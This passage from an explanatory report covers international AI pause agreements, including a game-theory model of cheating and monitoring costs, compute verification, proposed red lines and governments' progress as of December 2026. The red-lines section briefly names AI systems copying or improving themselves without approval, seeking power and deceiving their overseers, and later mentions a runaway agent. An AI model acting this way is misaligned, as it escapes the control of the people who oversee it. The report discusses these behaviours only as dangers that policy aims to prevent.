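If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but computing power keeps growing, so a country that starts cheating later in the pause can advance faster. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up secretly if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the other country has to discover the cheating and restart its own development.

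Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for a mutual pause, 1 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating successfully. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the race resumes and the cheating country gets 1. With a 32% chance of discovery, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5, so it is no better than keeping the agreement. As the catch-up time shrinks, countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring to keep the chance at 32%. Each country gains only 1.5 from a pause compared with an open race, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring.

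| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The two countries can sustain the pause until month 18.9. If they also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and verify it, the date moves to month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. If a country needs two months to restart development, the date falls to month 10.9.

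Agreements are harder between countries with equal computing power. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at Gan's starting cost. At half that cost, an agreement could at least begin.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. In the model, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheats anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, and a government might refuse to accept that. Gan's payoffs also assume less danger than the 75% scenario does. Under that scenario's risks, a race at the start would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, so its threat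 to restart would not be credible. The agreement could then work only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less deadly.

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" describes a much longer pause, from 2035 to 2040, under an agreement that the United States and China reach in 2029. To last five years, the pause would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's example, or other terms that keep the time needed to catch up from shrinking so fast. Limiting the growth of computing power would help most directly, because that time would then stop shrinking.

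### Checking that a country has stopped

Under Plan A, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited facilities. Computing power is practical to inspect because frontier training needs large numbers of chips. Inspectors can probably tell training from serving customers, but Gan acknowledges that they would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research. If an agreement allowed unlimited safety research, a country could therefore cheat by presenting capability research as safety research.

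The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside companies, backed by the government, would be enough for rules within one country. A state could evade inspection more easily than a company, since it can tamper with equipment or hide whole data centres. International agreements would therefore need stronger tools, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips, or modifications that let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. The project says that development of these tools needs to start early, because without preparation each country might have to shut down most of its advanced chips to prove that it had paused AI development.

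*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a way to organise inspections, modelled on nuclear arms control. An international agency would certify each country's regulation, with a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without certification. The ban gives countries that import chips a strong reason to join, but a country that can make its own has much less reason to. The proposal would also let the United States and its allies train frontier models together, a concentration of power that China would be unlikely to accept.

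As a smaller first step, IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. This would shorten the time needed to start a pause, so it would be useful even if neither government wants one yet.

### International red lines

Scientists from China and Western countries agreed on a set of red lines for AI at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). One was that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. The others covered AI systems seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving the people who oversee them. The statement shows that experts from rival countries can agree on which dangers to prevent, but it did not bind any government.

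A larger campaign began at the United Nations in September 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an enforceable international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support it, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and the Chinese developer Z.ai. It names no specific red lines because the organisers want scientists and diplomats to define them.

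The organisers held six workshops in five countries, and the same six areas came up each time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

This list covers the most severe dangers that Article 5 of the EU AI Act leaves out. But people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour red lines, so their agreement is weak evidence of what governments would sign. The six areas also need different kinds of limit. A country can ban a use of autonomous weapons without restricting the model inside them, while preventing loss of control may require limiting development.

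The organisers cite treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as evidence that rivals can cooperate. Chemical weapons are the most encouraging case, because inspectors oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But chemical weapons had little value outside war, whereas frontier AI is extremely valuable, and model files are much easier to copy than chemical stockpiles. The organisers also mention the landmine treaty, which smaller countries concluded without the largest military powers. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would achieve less, since most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

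### Why AI researchers disagree about red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they were split on whether red lines for it were a good idea. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a major response from developers or governments, which is weaker than an absolute ban.

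Several researchers thought that nobody could write the rule well. The term "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. Benchmark scores are easy to measure, but a dangerous model could score below the limit and a safe one above it. The prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found in twenty jurisdictions did not require this choice, because none states the capability level at which it applies.

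Enforcement was another concern. One researcher at a frontier company said that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and some thought it would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. They also disagreed about timing, since a red line that takes effect too early blocks useful work and one that takes effect too late is useless. One researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because everyone can see a simple rule and it is hard to argue around.

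Many of the sceptics preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Almost all participants supported some measure of this kind. Of the 25 participants, 17 expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the most capable systems for internal use, which would make reports especially useful. But reports alone would not stop a company, so a government would still have to decide how to respond to a worrying one.

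The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues invited took part, and the sample was not random. Some participants may also have changed their minds since, because the interviews took place before AI was speeding up research as much as it did in 2026.

### What governments have agreed by December 2026

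The organisers of the Global Call hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 would produce a document summarising clear and verifiable red lines. The document would not have been binding, because the dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make law. For the end of the year, the organisers suggested either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing countries to launch them. Both fall well short of the finished agreement in the original call, and by early December no treaty set red lines for frontier AI.

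Governments have agreed on some narrower points. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit AI capabilities. Later that year the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

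At a 2026 summit, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the need for guardrails on AI, and in September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not restrict what either country may build.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September with the words "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. These controls would give the United States more time to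 slow down alone, but they also give China a reason to suspect that an agreement is meant to keep it behind.
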